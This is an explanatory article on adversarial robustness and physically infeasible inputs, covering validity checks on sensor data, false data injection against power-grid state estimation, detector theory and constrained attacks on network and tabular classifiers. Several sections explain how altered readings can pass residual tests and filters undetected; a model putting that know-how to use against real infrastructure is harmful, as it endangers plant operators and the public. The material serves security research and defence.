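# Infeasible inputs and physical constraints in adversarial robustness

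## Why a system may discard an altered input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the familiar case, an image-recognition program labels a photograph correctly, but gives it a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Models that read other data, such as network traffic or meter readings from an industrial plant, can fail in the same way. A model's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving correct outputs under such alterations.

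To measure robustness, an evaluator must first say which alterations the attacker may make. The altered versions of an input that an evaluation allows form its perturbation set. In 2018 one choice of set dominated the literature on defences: Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers that shared it and called it the "standard rules". The evaluator draws a genuine input $x$ with correct label $y$ and allows every change $\delta$ whose size is at most some fixed $\epsilon$. A search then looks for the change that does the most harm:

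$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta, y)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct one, and $p$ determines how the evaluator measures the size of the perturbation. With $p = \infty$, for instance, no single number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The evaluator reports how often the model errs on $x + \delta_{adv}$. Because the search is approximate, the result can make a model look more robust than it is.

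This formula doesn't account for where inputs come from. That matters little for photographs, since almost any grid of pixel values makes a valid picture. It matters more for instrument readings and database records, because their numbers depend on one another and on the world. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) points out that attacks that ignore these dependencies may well cause a misclassification, but the input they produce is often implausible or easy to detect.

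The inputs that the real sensor, process or data format could produce form the feasible set, and everything else is the infeasible region. *Close to Reality* (2026) gives a formal version. The definition starts from a list of $m$ constraints, each of them true or false for a given input. If $V_i$ stands for all the inputs that break constraint number $i$, the infeasible region is

$$V = V_1 \cup V_2 \cup \dots \cup V_m,$$

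that is, every input that breaks at least one constraint. A patient record with a negative blood pressure belongs to $V$, although a computer can store the number without complaint.

### Where infeasible inputs come from

The preliminary 2018 edition of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) guide to instruments describes a hygrometer whose output ranges from 0 volts at 0% relative humidity to 1 volt at 100%. An output of 1.03 volts may come from drift or the device's ordinary tolerance, so the guide recommends recording it as 100% and treating only values beyond a further limit, such as 1.05 volts, as invalid.

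Limited resolution can also exclude an altered input. A 12-bit converter, which turns a voltage into a number, has steps of about 0.025% of its full scale, so a voltage change much smaller than one step usually won't change the number a model receives. Image files have a similar limit because each pixel value must be a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched over continuous pixel values and then rounded the result. They found that rounding rarely mattered for attacks that change pixels by 10%, but did matter for the much smaller changes their method could find.

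*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools. Fourteen lost some of their success once the altered images were rounded to whole-number pixel values, and in bad cases the success rate fell from 100% to 10%. But rounding gives defenders little protection, because it spoils particular adversarial examples and leaves plenty of others to find. When the same group searched among whole-number images from the start, their attack succeeded almost every time.

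Physical quantities can also change only so fast. Zahumenský (2004), in *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, a proposal to a WMO expert team, suggests limits for stations that take a sample every ten seconds. A sample is suspect if its air temperature differs from the previous sample's by more than 2 °C, or its pressure by more than 0.3 hectopascals. Both temperatures may be ordinary for the site, but the air does not normally change that much in ten seconds.

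Data formats and derived features also constrain inputs. A model that inspects network traffic may receive the number of packets in a connection, their average size and the total number of bytes, which must equal the number of packets times their average size. Mohaisen and Chen (2019) warn in *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* that changing the features of a flow independently may corrupt the flow. Similarly, an attacker can add noise to the counts and flags that a malware detector computes from a program, but this requires access to the detector's internals after it has read the file. A real file built to match the altered counts may no longer run. If the attacker instead starts from the file and makes only changes that keep the program intact, those changes may not fool the detector.

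### A junction with three flow meters

Conservation laws link the readings of different sensors. Suppose two pipes carry water into a junction and one carries it out. The inflow meters read 4 and 6 litres per second, and the outflow meter reads 10. The pipes are full and the junction stores no water, so total inflow must equal outflow. Each meter measures from 0 to 20 litres per second, and the valves cannot change the flow in any pipe by more than 1 litre per second within a second. Ordinary measurement error never makes the measured total inflow and outflow differ by more than 0.3 litres per second. Once a second, a model takes the three readings and classifies whether a pump should keep running.

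An attacker who replaces the readings with −1, 11 and 10 preserves the balance exactly, but the first meter cannot report a negative flow, so a range test rejects the sample. If this is the first sample after a restart, the range test is the only one of the three tests that can catch it, because the balance holds and there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

Readings of 7, 3 and 10, one second after the genuine ones, lie within range and balance as well. They would require the first flow to rise by 3 litres per second in a single second, and a rate-of-change test rejects them. Finally, 5, 6 and 10 pass both of these tests, since one meter has moved by an amount that the valves allow. But 11 litres now enter for every 10 that leave, and a balance test rejects the sample. (The difference of 1 is a residual, the gap between a measurement and what a physical model predicts from the other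 measurements.)

Under the standard rules with $p = \infty$ and $\epsilon = 1$, an evaluator would allow every reading in a cube around the genuine one, with the first meter anywhere from 3 to 5, the second from 5 to 7 and the third from 9 to 11. All of these readings pass the range and rate tests. Only about 22% of the cube's volume lies within 0.3 of balance, so this one law excludes more than three quarters of an ordinary perturbation set. This is only limited reassurance, because an attacker does not pick points at random, and a competent search may find a harmful reading if the remaining volume contains one.

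Tests of this kind are validity checks, which a system applies to an input before acting on it. They long predate concern about adversarial examples and are usually meant to catch broken instruments. Besides checks on range and rate of change, the WMO guide lists a check that a reading still varies, because a jammed wind gauge can keep reporting a plausible number for hours. Other checks compare readings from different instruments, because the dew point, for example, cannot exceed the air temperature. Some compare two pressure cells inside one barometer.

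The inputs that pass form the accepted set, which only approximates the feasible set. Engineers set the limits by judgement. Tighter limits raise the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine inputs the check rejects, while looser limits let more impossible inputs through. The test procedure also affects which inputs pass. In Zahumenský's rate test for raw samples, the station leaves a suspect sample out of its average but still compares the next sample with it. A false temperature that jumps by 10 °C and then stays put therefore fails once and passes from then on. A second test, on one-minute values, allows a step of at most 3 °C and should catch the jump, though it flags the value only as doubtful.

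### What happens after a rejection

The simplest way to handle a rejected sample is to drop it. For most quantities, Zahumenský proposes that a station compute a one-minute value only if at least two thirds of the samples remain, and otherwise mark the value as missing. At six samples a minute, the station needs four, so dropping a single bad sample has almost no effect, but dropping three in the same minute leaves the value missing.

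Industrial systems often attach a grade to each value instead of silently deleting it. The OPC Foundation's widely used standard for exchanging such data has three grades: good, uncertain and bad. According to its *StatusCode* page, a client cannot use a result graded bad. The OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* describe what can replace a lost reading. A system can hold the last good value, with a warning that it may be out of date. It can fall back on other sensors, and one code marks a value based on fewer good sources than required. An operator can also disconnect the input and enter a number by hand, which has its own code and counts as good.

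Some systems raise an alarm or refer a reading to a person when automatic checks cannot determine whether it is valid. The WMO guide suggests an alarm when the readings from two pressure cells in one barometer differ by more than, for example, 0.3 hectopascals. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) requires a person to inspect any data point that its automatic tests flag as suspect.

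Some of these responses give an attacker much more opportunity than others. At the junction, holding 4, 6 and 10 for one second is harmless. But if someone can make the check reject every sample for ten minutes, the pump runs on old readings for that whole time, however much the real flow changes. Rejected samples can therefore pose a risk, depending on what the system does after rejecting them, although some experimental work on network data claims they pose none.

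### Impossible, unusual and out of reach

Discussions of feasibility often conflate three reasons for discounting an altered input. At the junction, a reading of −1 is impossible because no working meter of that type produces it. Readings of 9, 1 and 10 are possible but unusual. The valves could produce them in five seconds, but the plant may never have run that way. Readings of 5, 6 and 11 are possible and ordinary, but an attacker who controls only the first meter cannot produce them by tampering, because the third meter will still read 10.

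A system that confuses the first two discards the information it most needs. A pipe that bursts at the junction can also give readings of 5, 6 and 10 litres per second, because one litre per second is escaping through the crack. The balance test assumes an intact pipe, so it correctly detects a problem but wrongly blames the meters. NOAA flags some oceanographic data as "suspect or of high interest", separately from "fail", so that unusual readings get attention without being treated as worthless.

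Formal definitions can also blur the line between inputs that are impossible and inputs that break a rule. *Close to Reality* places both negative blood pressure and a loan applicant under 18 in the infeasible region. Yet a 17-year-old can submit a loan application, even though it breaks a lending rule and the bank may be right to refuse it.

Feasibility is the same for every attacker, but the inputs an attacker can produce depend on where they intervene. Someone who tampers with the water can only cause flows that the pipes and valves permit, while someone who breaks into the network between the meters and the model can write any number, including −1, and only the validity check can keep it from the model. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to make such differences explicit by stating in each security paper what the attacker can do and what input the attacker starts from, and by tying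 those assumptions to at least one real system.

The fixed distance did badly against that demand. The group looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Fixed-distance rules leave out many possible attacks like this, which is the opposite fault to allowing impossible ones. The group also tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken under its own distance rule. They altered only the background pixels, by any amount, and the defence failed every time, although every digit stayed legible. The fixed distance also leaves out possible values at the junction, where 9, 1 and 10 lie well outside the cube although the plant can reach them.

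Goodfellow, one of the group, added that work on small changes can still be useful as basic research into how neural networks behave. According to the paper, the fixed distance began as a toy problem, chosen because it would be easy to evaluate. For that purpose it may not matter whether a sensor could produce the input, but it matters a great deal to the owner of a pump. Suppose the model would wrongly stop the pump on readings of 5, 6 and 10, but the balance test removes those readings before they reach the model. Testing the model alone would show an error, while testing the whole system would show a rejection, which may be harmless or may be what the attacker wanted. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether an altered input that the system would reject should count against the model.

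## What theory says a validity check can and cannot exclude

Part of the answer depends on what an attacker can still do once the check is in place. Without a check, the attacker searches the perturbation set $B(x)$ for the altered input $x'$ that maximises the loss of the model $f$:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

With a check whose accepted set is $A$, only accepted inputs reach the model, and the problem becomes

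$$\max_{x' \in B(x) \cap A} L(f(x'), y)$$

Adding the check cannot raise this maximum, because every input in $B(x) \cap A$ is also in $B(x)$. But if the most harmful input passes the check, the maximum stays the same. At the junction, the perturbation set was the cube of readings within 1 litre per second of the genuine 4, 6 and 10. About 22% of that cube passes the balance test, and the attacker needs only one harmful reading in that part.

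The restricted problem assumes that a rejected input gains the attacker nothing. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, defend that assumption for network traffic and phishing pages, arguing that any vigilant system could discard samples that break the rules of the domain, so such samples pose no risk. But if the attacker can cause a rejection, and a rejection causes the defender a loss of $C$, the worst outcome is the larger of $C$ and the restricted maximum. A check can then leave the defender worse off than no check. For example, ten minutes of stale readings at the junction could easily do more damage than one wrong classification.

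Because $A$ and the feasible set differ, an altered input can fall into any of four cases:

| | The check accepts the input | The check rejects the input |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The defender bears the full cost of any wrong output. Example: readings of 5, 6 and 11 when the true flows are 4, 6 and 10. | The defender loses a reading that may be genuine and urgent. Example: readings of 5, 6 and 10 from a burst pipe. |
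| Infeasible | The defender bears the full cost of any wrong output, though a better check would have prevented it. Example: readings of 4, 9 and 10 in a plant that tests only the range. | The defender avoids a wrong output and pays only for the missing reading. Example: readings of −1, 11 and 10. |

A validity check can show that a set of readings could be true together, but not that they are true. Limits tight enough to reject the false readings of 5, 6 and 11 would also reject the same readings on a day when they are true.

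Infeasible inputs that pass the validity check deserve more attention than they usually get. The training data probably contained nothing like them, so the model's behavior on them is unknown. A constraint-aware attack searches only among inputs that satisfy stated constraints, so it misses these infeasible inputs if those constraints are stricter than the deployed check. To measure the deployed system, an evaluator needs to search all the inputs the check accepts.

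Sheatsley and colleagues faced this trade-off when they learned their rules from data. They used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule about the features and deletes each one that an observation breaks. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features and only two observations, one with both features "no" and one with both "yes". The surviving rules require the features to agree, so a check built on them would reject every mixed input, even legitimate ones. They show that a learned rule set guaranteed to admit only valid inputs amounts to memorising the training data. Looser rules admit valid inputs missing from the data, but also some invalid ones. For their worst case, they therefore give the attacker the loosest rules that the data support, which is the cautious choice when claiming robustness.

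### The residual test and the changes it misses

Power-grid engineers have a precise form of the balance test. A control centre needs to know the state of the grid, chiefly the voltage angles at its buses (the points where lines meet), but its meters record power flows. It therefore estimates the state from the meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analyse a common linear approximation:

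$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ holds the $n$ unknown state variables, $z$ the $m$ meter readings and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Because $m$ normally exceeds $n$, the meters carry more information than the estimate strictly needs. The control centre computes the best-fitting state

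$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to accurate meters. It then forms the residual $r = z - H\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm if the norm $\|r\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The junction is a small example with two unknown inflows and three meters:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the meters are equally accurate, $W$ drops out. Readings of (5, 6, 10) give estimated inflows of about 4.67 and 5.67, and so an estimated outflow of about 10.33. The residual is (1/3, 1/3, −1/3), and its norm is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.3, the system raises an alarm, but the faulty meter can't be identified from the residual because its three entries have the same size. Readings of (5, 6, 11) fit the inflows 5 and 6 exactly and give a residual of zero.

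Liu and colleagues show that this second result holds for a whole family of changes. Suppose the attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$. The new best-fitting state is $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The residual is unchanged, so if the original readings passed, the altered ones pass too, and the estimated state is wrong by $c$, which the attacker chooses. The change from (4, 6, 10) to (5, 6, 11) has this form with $c = (1, 0)$.

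The junction's other two tests do little to stop it. The attacker can change two meters' readings by 1 litre per second each second and stay within the rate limit. After ten seconds the meters could read 14, 6 and 20, with a residual of zero throughout. The rate test only slows the attacker down, and the range test sets a limit only once the outflow meter reaches the top of its range, as it has here.

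An attacker who controls only one meter can change much less without being detected. If the readings balance, changing that meter's reading by $\delta$ produces a residual of norm $|\delta|/\sqrt{3}$, so with a threshold of 0.3 the largest undetected change is $0.3\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.52 litres per second. (The earlier balance test was stricter because it applied its limit of 0.3 to the imbalance itself.) Measurement error can increase this maximum. If the genuine readings are already out of balance by 0.3 in one direction, the attacker can change the meter's reading by about 0.82 in the other.

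Engineers can lower the threshold, but only by accepting more false alarms. If each junction meter has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 litres per second, a threshold of 0.26 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 864 false alarms a day at one sample per second. Reducing them to about one a day requires a threshold of 0.44. Starting from balanced readings, the largest change an attacker can make to a single meter without raising an alarm then grows from 0.45 to 0.76 litres per second.

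If the meters are equally accurate, any alteration splits into a part of the form $Hc$ and a remainder at right angles to it, and only the remainder affects the residual. At the junction, the balanced readings form a plane in three-dimensional space, and the residual norm is the distance from that plane. The test accepts readings inside a slab 0.6 thick centered on the plane, so it limits how far an attacker can move the readings perpendicular to the plane but not how far they can move them parallel to it.

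The number of meters an attacker controls determines which of these movements the attacker can make. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version under the same title, prove that an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always construct a change that the test misses, because there are more numbers to choose than equations to satisfy. At the junction, $m - n$ is 1, so any two meters are enough.

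In a real grid, an attacker may need far fewer meters than this guarantee suggests. One standard test grid has 300 buses and 1,122 meters. With roughly one state variable per bus, the theorem guarantees that an attack exists only if the attacker controls more than about 820 meters. But in simulations by Liu and colleagues, ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable, because each state variable affects only a few meters.

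Whether an extra meter helps depends on where the operator puts it. A second outflow meter at the junction would expose an attacker who controls one inflow meter and the original outflow meter. It would not expose someone who controls both inflow meters, since they can raise one reading and lower the other by the same amount. If the operator instead secures enough meters to determine the whole state, no undetectable change remains beyond what the threshold tolerates. At the junction, securing any two of the three original meters would limit the attacker to a change of 0.52.

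The linear model also makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Physical grids follow non-linear equations, and Liu and colleagues expect attacks based on the linear approximation to have limited effect on large grids. An attacker also needs the current layout, which changes with maintenance and is normally available only in the control centre, and experienced operators may notice something odd. A non-linear model is still vulnerable, but the attacker needs to know the current state estimate $\hat{x}$ as well as the layout. If the readings depend on the state through a function $h$, adding $h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$ to the readings makes the state $\hat{x} + c$ fit as well as $\hat{x}$ did before.

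The number of directions a validity check leaves open does not show how much damage they allow. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own count for pedestrian flows in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many researchers who could not make image classifiers robust turned to detecting altered images, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors and bypassed them all. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know the detector was there. Adversarial examples need not have the properties that the detectors' developers thought were intrinsic to them.

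*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to be suspicious of detectors. A detector here is a classifier with an extra output, "reject". It is robust on an input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered $x$ counts as an error, so a detector cannot qualify as robust by rejecting everything.

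From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the classifier copies the label, which is correct. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself lies there. Whichever accepted input $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

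$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$ and did not reject $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct. Error-correcting codes work the same way, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input within $\epsilon/2$ of one it labels differently. The drawback is that it also rejects genuine inputs close to a boundary between classes.

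The search in the first construction is usually intractable when the detector is a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses the theorem to judge published claims. He notes that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. A claim of very robust detection should therefore be about as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification.

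He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was claimed to be 75% accurate against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. That implies a classifier that is 75% accurate against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier was 30% accurate. Most of the developers had not tested their detectors against an adaptive attacker, who knows the check and takes it into account.

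A model combined with a balance test is also a detector in this sense. The construction can be fast here because range, rate and balance limits on a linear system define a convex accepted set, with no holes or dents, in which a computer can easily find the reading nearest to a rejected one. If the junction's check and model together are robust at distance $\epsilon$, the operator could replace each rejected reading with the nearest accepted one and classify that, which would give robustness at $\epsilon/2$ with no rejections. Rejecting readings instead of correcting them therefore increases the robust distance by at most a factor of two.

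The theorem doesn't limit how much physical knowledge can add. A model that ignores the balance law may fail under very small input changes, and adding the law could improve it by far more than a factor of two, whether the system uses the law to reject inputs or to correct them. Tramèr's grounds for suspecting impressive detection results are also weaker here, because conservation of mass holds however many training samples the engineers collected. Such a result in a plant with spare meters need not imply a breakthrough in machine learning, but it still needs a test against an adaptive attacker.

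The proof holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of meters that differ between two sets of readings. The junction's balance test can detect a large change to any one meter, so by the coding argument it should be able to correct half as many, which rounds down to zero. For example, the readings (5, 6, 10) fail the test, but a change to one meter could have produced them from (4, 6, 10), (5, 5, 10) or (5, 6, 11), and the operator cannot tell which.

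Other limits on attackers cannot be expressed as a distance. Tramèr's example is adversarial patches, printed patterns that alter one connected area of an image. The usual measure of their size violates the triangle inequality. A distance also cannot describe an attacker who can add bytes to a program but not remove them, because a distance must be the same in both directions.

### On and off the surface of natural data

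Engineers know exactly where genuine readings at the junction lie, apart from measurement error. Nobody has such an equation for photographs, but many researchers assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. On one popular account, adversarial examples work because they lie off this surface, where the model had no training data. If that were the whole explanation, a check that measured distance from the surface could exclude them.

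Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the account on images they had generated themselves, so they knew the surface. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. They then ran an ordinary attack on the pixels and, for each attacked image, looked for the nearest image that their process could have produced with the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle, as a change to a single meter partly does at the junction. Handwritten characters gave similar results, although there they could only approximate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

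The group then searched along the surface by altering the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. An altered image counted only if its true label stayed the same, so turning a 5 into a real 6 did not count. Such examples were much harder to find, but the group found them in every dataset it tried. Some made the strokes of a letter bolder, and one removed the tail of a handwritten 8.

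With more training data, the success rate of these on-surface attacks fell along with the model's ordinary test error, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-surface adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that could occur naturally. The evidence is strongest for the synthetic letters, because for the other datasets a neural network had to learn the surface, and some of the images it generated, especially of faces, were clearly unrealistic.

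On-surface examples are feasible inputs in the four-case table, and a good check accepts them, so the remedy has to be a better model. For sensor readings even a perfect model may not be enough, because the correct decision about the pump depends on the water itself, whereas the correct label of a photograph depends on what the photograph shows (the tailless 8 is still an 8). If the true flows are 4, 6 and 10 and the readings are 5, 6 and 11, a model can make a decision that is right for the readings but wrong for the plant.

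The finding that ordinary attacks leave the surface also does not show that a check would stop most attackers. Those attacks could search anywhere, and leaving the surface was the easiest way to fool the model. An adaptive attacker facing a distance check would search near the surface instead. On-surface examples were harder to find, which suggests that the check would make the attack harder, but the experiments did not include such a check.

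In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest why attacks that leave the surface work so well. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, natural images of one class varied in about 10. If the inputs that a network confidently classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, some of them probably lie close to a photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, those whose confident regions had fewer dimensions tended to be more robust, but even the most robust networks had confident regions with far more dimensions than natural images.

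This measure counts the directions in which the samples spread, not the share of the space they fill, so the region could still have many gaps. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions, against about 20 for natural images. The difference is large on either measure, which suggests that a model's own confidence is a poor validity check. In the group's examples, the network confidently classified images that look like pure noise to a person.

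Compressing images to their main directions of variation before training does not improve robustness as expected, which suggests that the extra dimensions are not the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) try to explain why in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They treat directions in which the data vary a lot as lying along the surface, and directions in which the data vary little as leading off it.

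Their example is a model that must tell birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies a great deal and is enough to classify most examples, but the largest insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the model also needs the beak. Ordinary training methods learn quickly from features that vary a lot and slowly from those that vary little. Training may therefore stop when the model classifies every example correctly but its decision boundary is still too close to some of them. They prove this slow convergence for two simple linear models. In their experiments with neural networks, much longer training or a method less sensitive to these differences in variation greatly improved robustness.

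On this account, the directions that lead off the surface can carry information that the model needs, so a defence that discards them loses it. Haldar and colleagues had image classifiers in mind, but the same problem arises at the junction. The imbalance between inflow and outflow there hardly varies from day to day. Replacing each set of readings with the nearest balanced set would remove many false values, but it would also hide a burst pipe, which shows up only as an imbalance.

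## Computer experiments on network and tabular data

Sheatsley and colleagues argue that a system can safely discard samples that break the rules of their domain. Even if it can, the protection depends on how many adversarial examples break the rules and whether an attacker can find others that obey them. Researchers have tested both on tables of network connections, web pages, loan applications and sensor readings, in which each row is a sample and each column is a feature. These experiments are easy to run because the attacker only edits numbers in a file and a program checks the rules, but an edited row may not correspond to anything that someone could send.

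### Samples that break the rules

The group used two datasets. NSL-KDD, which is based on traffic from 1999, holds about 150,000 records of network connections, each either harmless or one of four kinds of attack. The other describes 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones. To keep rule learning manageable, the group cut the network features from 41 to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The phishing model exceeded 94% accuracy with only ten features.

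Valiant's algorithm, which deletes every candidate rule that an observation breaks, handles categories in the same way as yes-or-no features. For example, SSH, DNS and NTP are network services, and TCP and UDP are two ways of carrying data across a network. If a dataset contains SSH and DNS connections over TCP, and DNS and NTP connections over UDP, the algorithm can learn that SSH requires TCP and NTP requires UDP, while DNS may use either. For numerical features, the group first divided the values into ranges and treated each range as a category.

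The experiments used looser rules than this example needs. Each rule names one value for every feature, and a sample obeys the rule if it has at least one of those values. With only a protocol and a service, one rule would be "the connection uses TCP or the service is SSH". The DNS connection over UDP breaks this rule, and the four observations together break the other five rules of this form, so no rule would remain to reject an impossible SSH connection over UDP. With more features, the algorithm keeps many more rules, and it kept 5,330 for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

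The group then attacked its models with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that takes many small steps in directions that raise the model's loss. If a step leaves the perturbation set, PGD moves the sample back into it. Each step could move a numerical feature by 1% of its range. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the altered samples broke a learned rule, and in the worst case 82% did.

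Next, the group tried to make the invalid samples valid using a solver for logical formulas. The solver kept most features as the attack left them and searched for new values of the others that satisfied every rule. It could change at most 20% of the features, which is two in either dataset, and it worked on those whose current values satisfied the fewest rules. For instance, if an attack had changed an SSH connection from TCP to UDP, the solver might change the service to DNS. The repaired sample is valid but may no longer fool the model, because the solver checks only the rules. Features also had to stay within the range seen for the sample's own class, so that a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server could not escape detection by shrinking to a small amount.

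Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data. Some of this gain is real protection, since the model classified many of the repaired samples correctly. But the group also counted every sample the solver could not repair as correctly classified, including about 40% of the PGD samples on the phishing data. A valid adversarial example could still exist near a sample that the solver failed to repair by changing two features.

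The group built an attack better suited to the rules. It changes only the most influential feature at each step, whereas PGD changes nearly all features. After ten steps, at most 10% of the new attack's samples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver could repair almost all of the new attack's invalid samples.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar share of invalid samples in NSL-KDD, using their own rules. They ran seven standard attacks on malicious connections only, against a neural network with three hidden layers. A filter then rounded yes-or-no features to 0 or 1 and discarded any connection that did not have exactly one protocol, or whose service or status flag did not match that protocol. Up to 80.3% of the samples were invalid, and for most attacks, severity (the paper's term for damage, given as a percentage)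 fell by between 52% and 99.8%.

The group also tried the samples on seven other classifiers, which the attacker had not seen. Filtering reduced PGD's severity from 53.8% to 1.7% against a support vector machine and from 54.4% to 0.16% against a convolutional neural network. It weakened Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, much less. That attack's severity fell from 35.8% to 25.6% against the support vector machine and from 39.2% to 31.4% against a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

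In one case severity rose after filtering, from 35.4% to 44.1%. A filter that only rounds and removes samples is very unlikely to make an attack more successful, so the group probably calculated severity over the surviving samples, not all attempts. The filter has no rule linking bytes, packets and duration, although the paper criticises earlier work for neglecting such numerical links.

Both sets of results use NSL-KDD. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this dataset too old to represent modern networks. They also point out that one of the earliest studies of attacks on intrusion detection let the attacker change every feature freely, including categories. A high share of invalid samples is unsurprising when the attack is not constrained to give each connection only one protocol.

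### Attacks that search for valid samples

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, define feasibility by starting from the raw data. A program computes each feature from a raw record $R$, such as a log of network connections, with an operator such as a minimum, an average or a total. A feature vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ is feasible if a single $R$ exists from which the operators produce all of its entries:

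$$z_i = \mathrm{Op}_j(R) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and some operator } \mathrm{Op}_j$$

In one example, four features must sum to 1. The values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 are feasible, but 0.5, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.4 are infeasible because they sum to 1.36.

This definition is stricter than a list of rules. For example, a record could list a connection with 3 packets, an average packet size of 100.5 bytes and a total of 301.5 bytes. These values satisfy the rule that the total equals the number of packets times their average size, but no real connection could produce them because packets contain whole numbers of bytes.

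The attack keeps every intermediate sample feasible. At each step it picks the feature with the greatest influence on the model's output, changes it, and recalculates all the features that depend on it. If the result is too far from the original, the attack halves the change until the sample is close enough. Finally, it converts the features back into raw data. In one test, adding 12 network connections to a log made a botnet detector classify malicious activity as harmless. This only requires sending extra traffic, which is easy for an attacker who already controls an infected computer.

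*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* treats the rules as part of the search. It looks for the smallest change that satisfies them and fools the model:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le b \ \text{ and } \ y\,f(x+\delta) < 0$$

The functions $g$ and limits $b$ express the rules. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the model's output $f$ has the same sign as $y$ when the model is right. Unlike FENCE, this attack may pass through invalid samples on its way to a valid one. It adds a penalty for each broken rule and raises that penalty if the rule stays broken.

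The paper compares its attack, CAPx, with PGD and with MoEvA2, published by Simonetto and colleagues in 2021. MoEvA2 keeps a population of altered samples, recombines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the model with a small, valid change. The paper tests the attacks on five datasets, each with a neural network classifier, and limits the Euclidean size of the change to 0.4. An attack succeeded only if the altered sample fooled the model and obeyed the rules. The table gives the success rates in percent.

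| Data | Origin of the rules | PGD | CAPx, short search | MoEvA2, short search | CAPx, long search | MoEvA2, long search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | Declared | 0.0 | 45.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| Network traffic | Declared | 2.2 | 83.8 | 63.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Medical-device traffic | Declared and learned | 12.6 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
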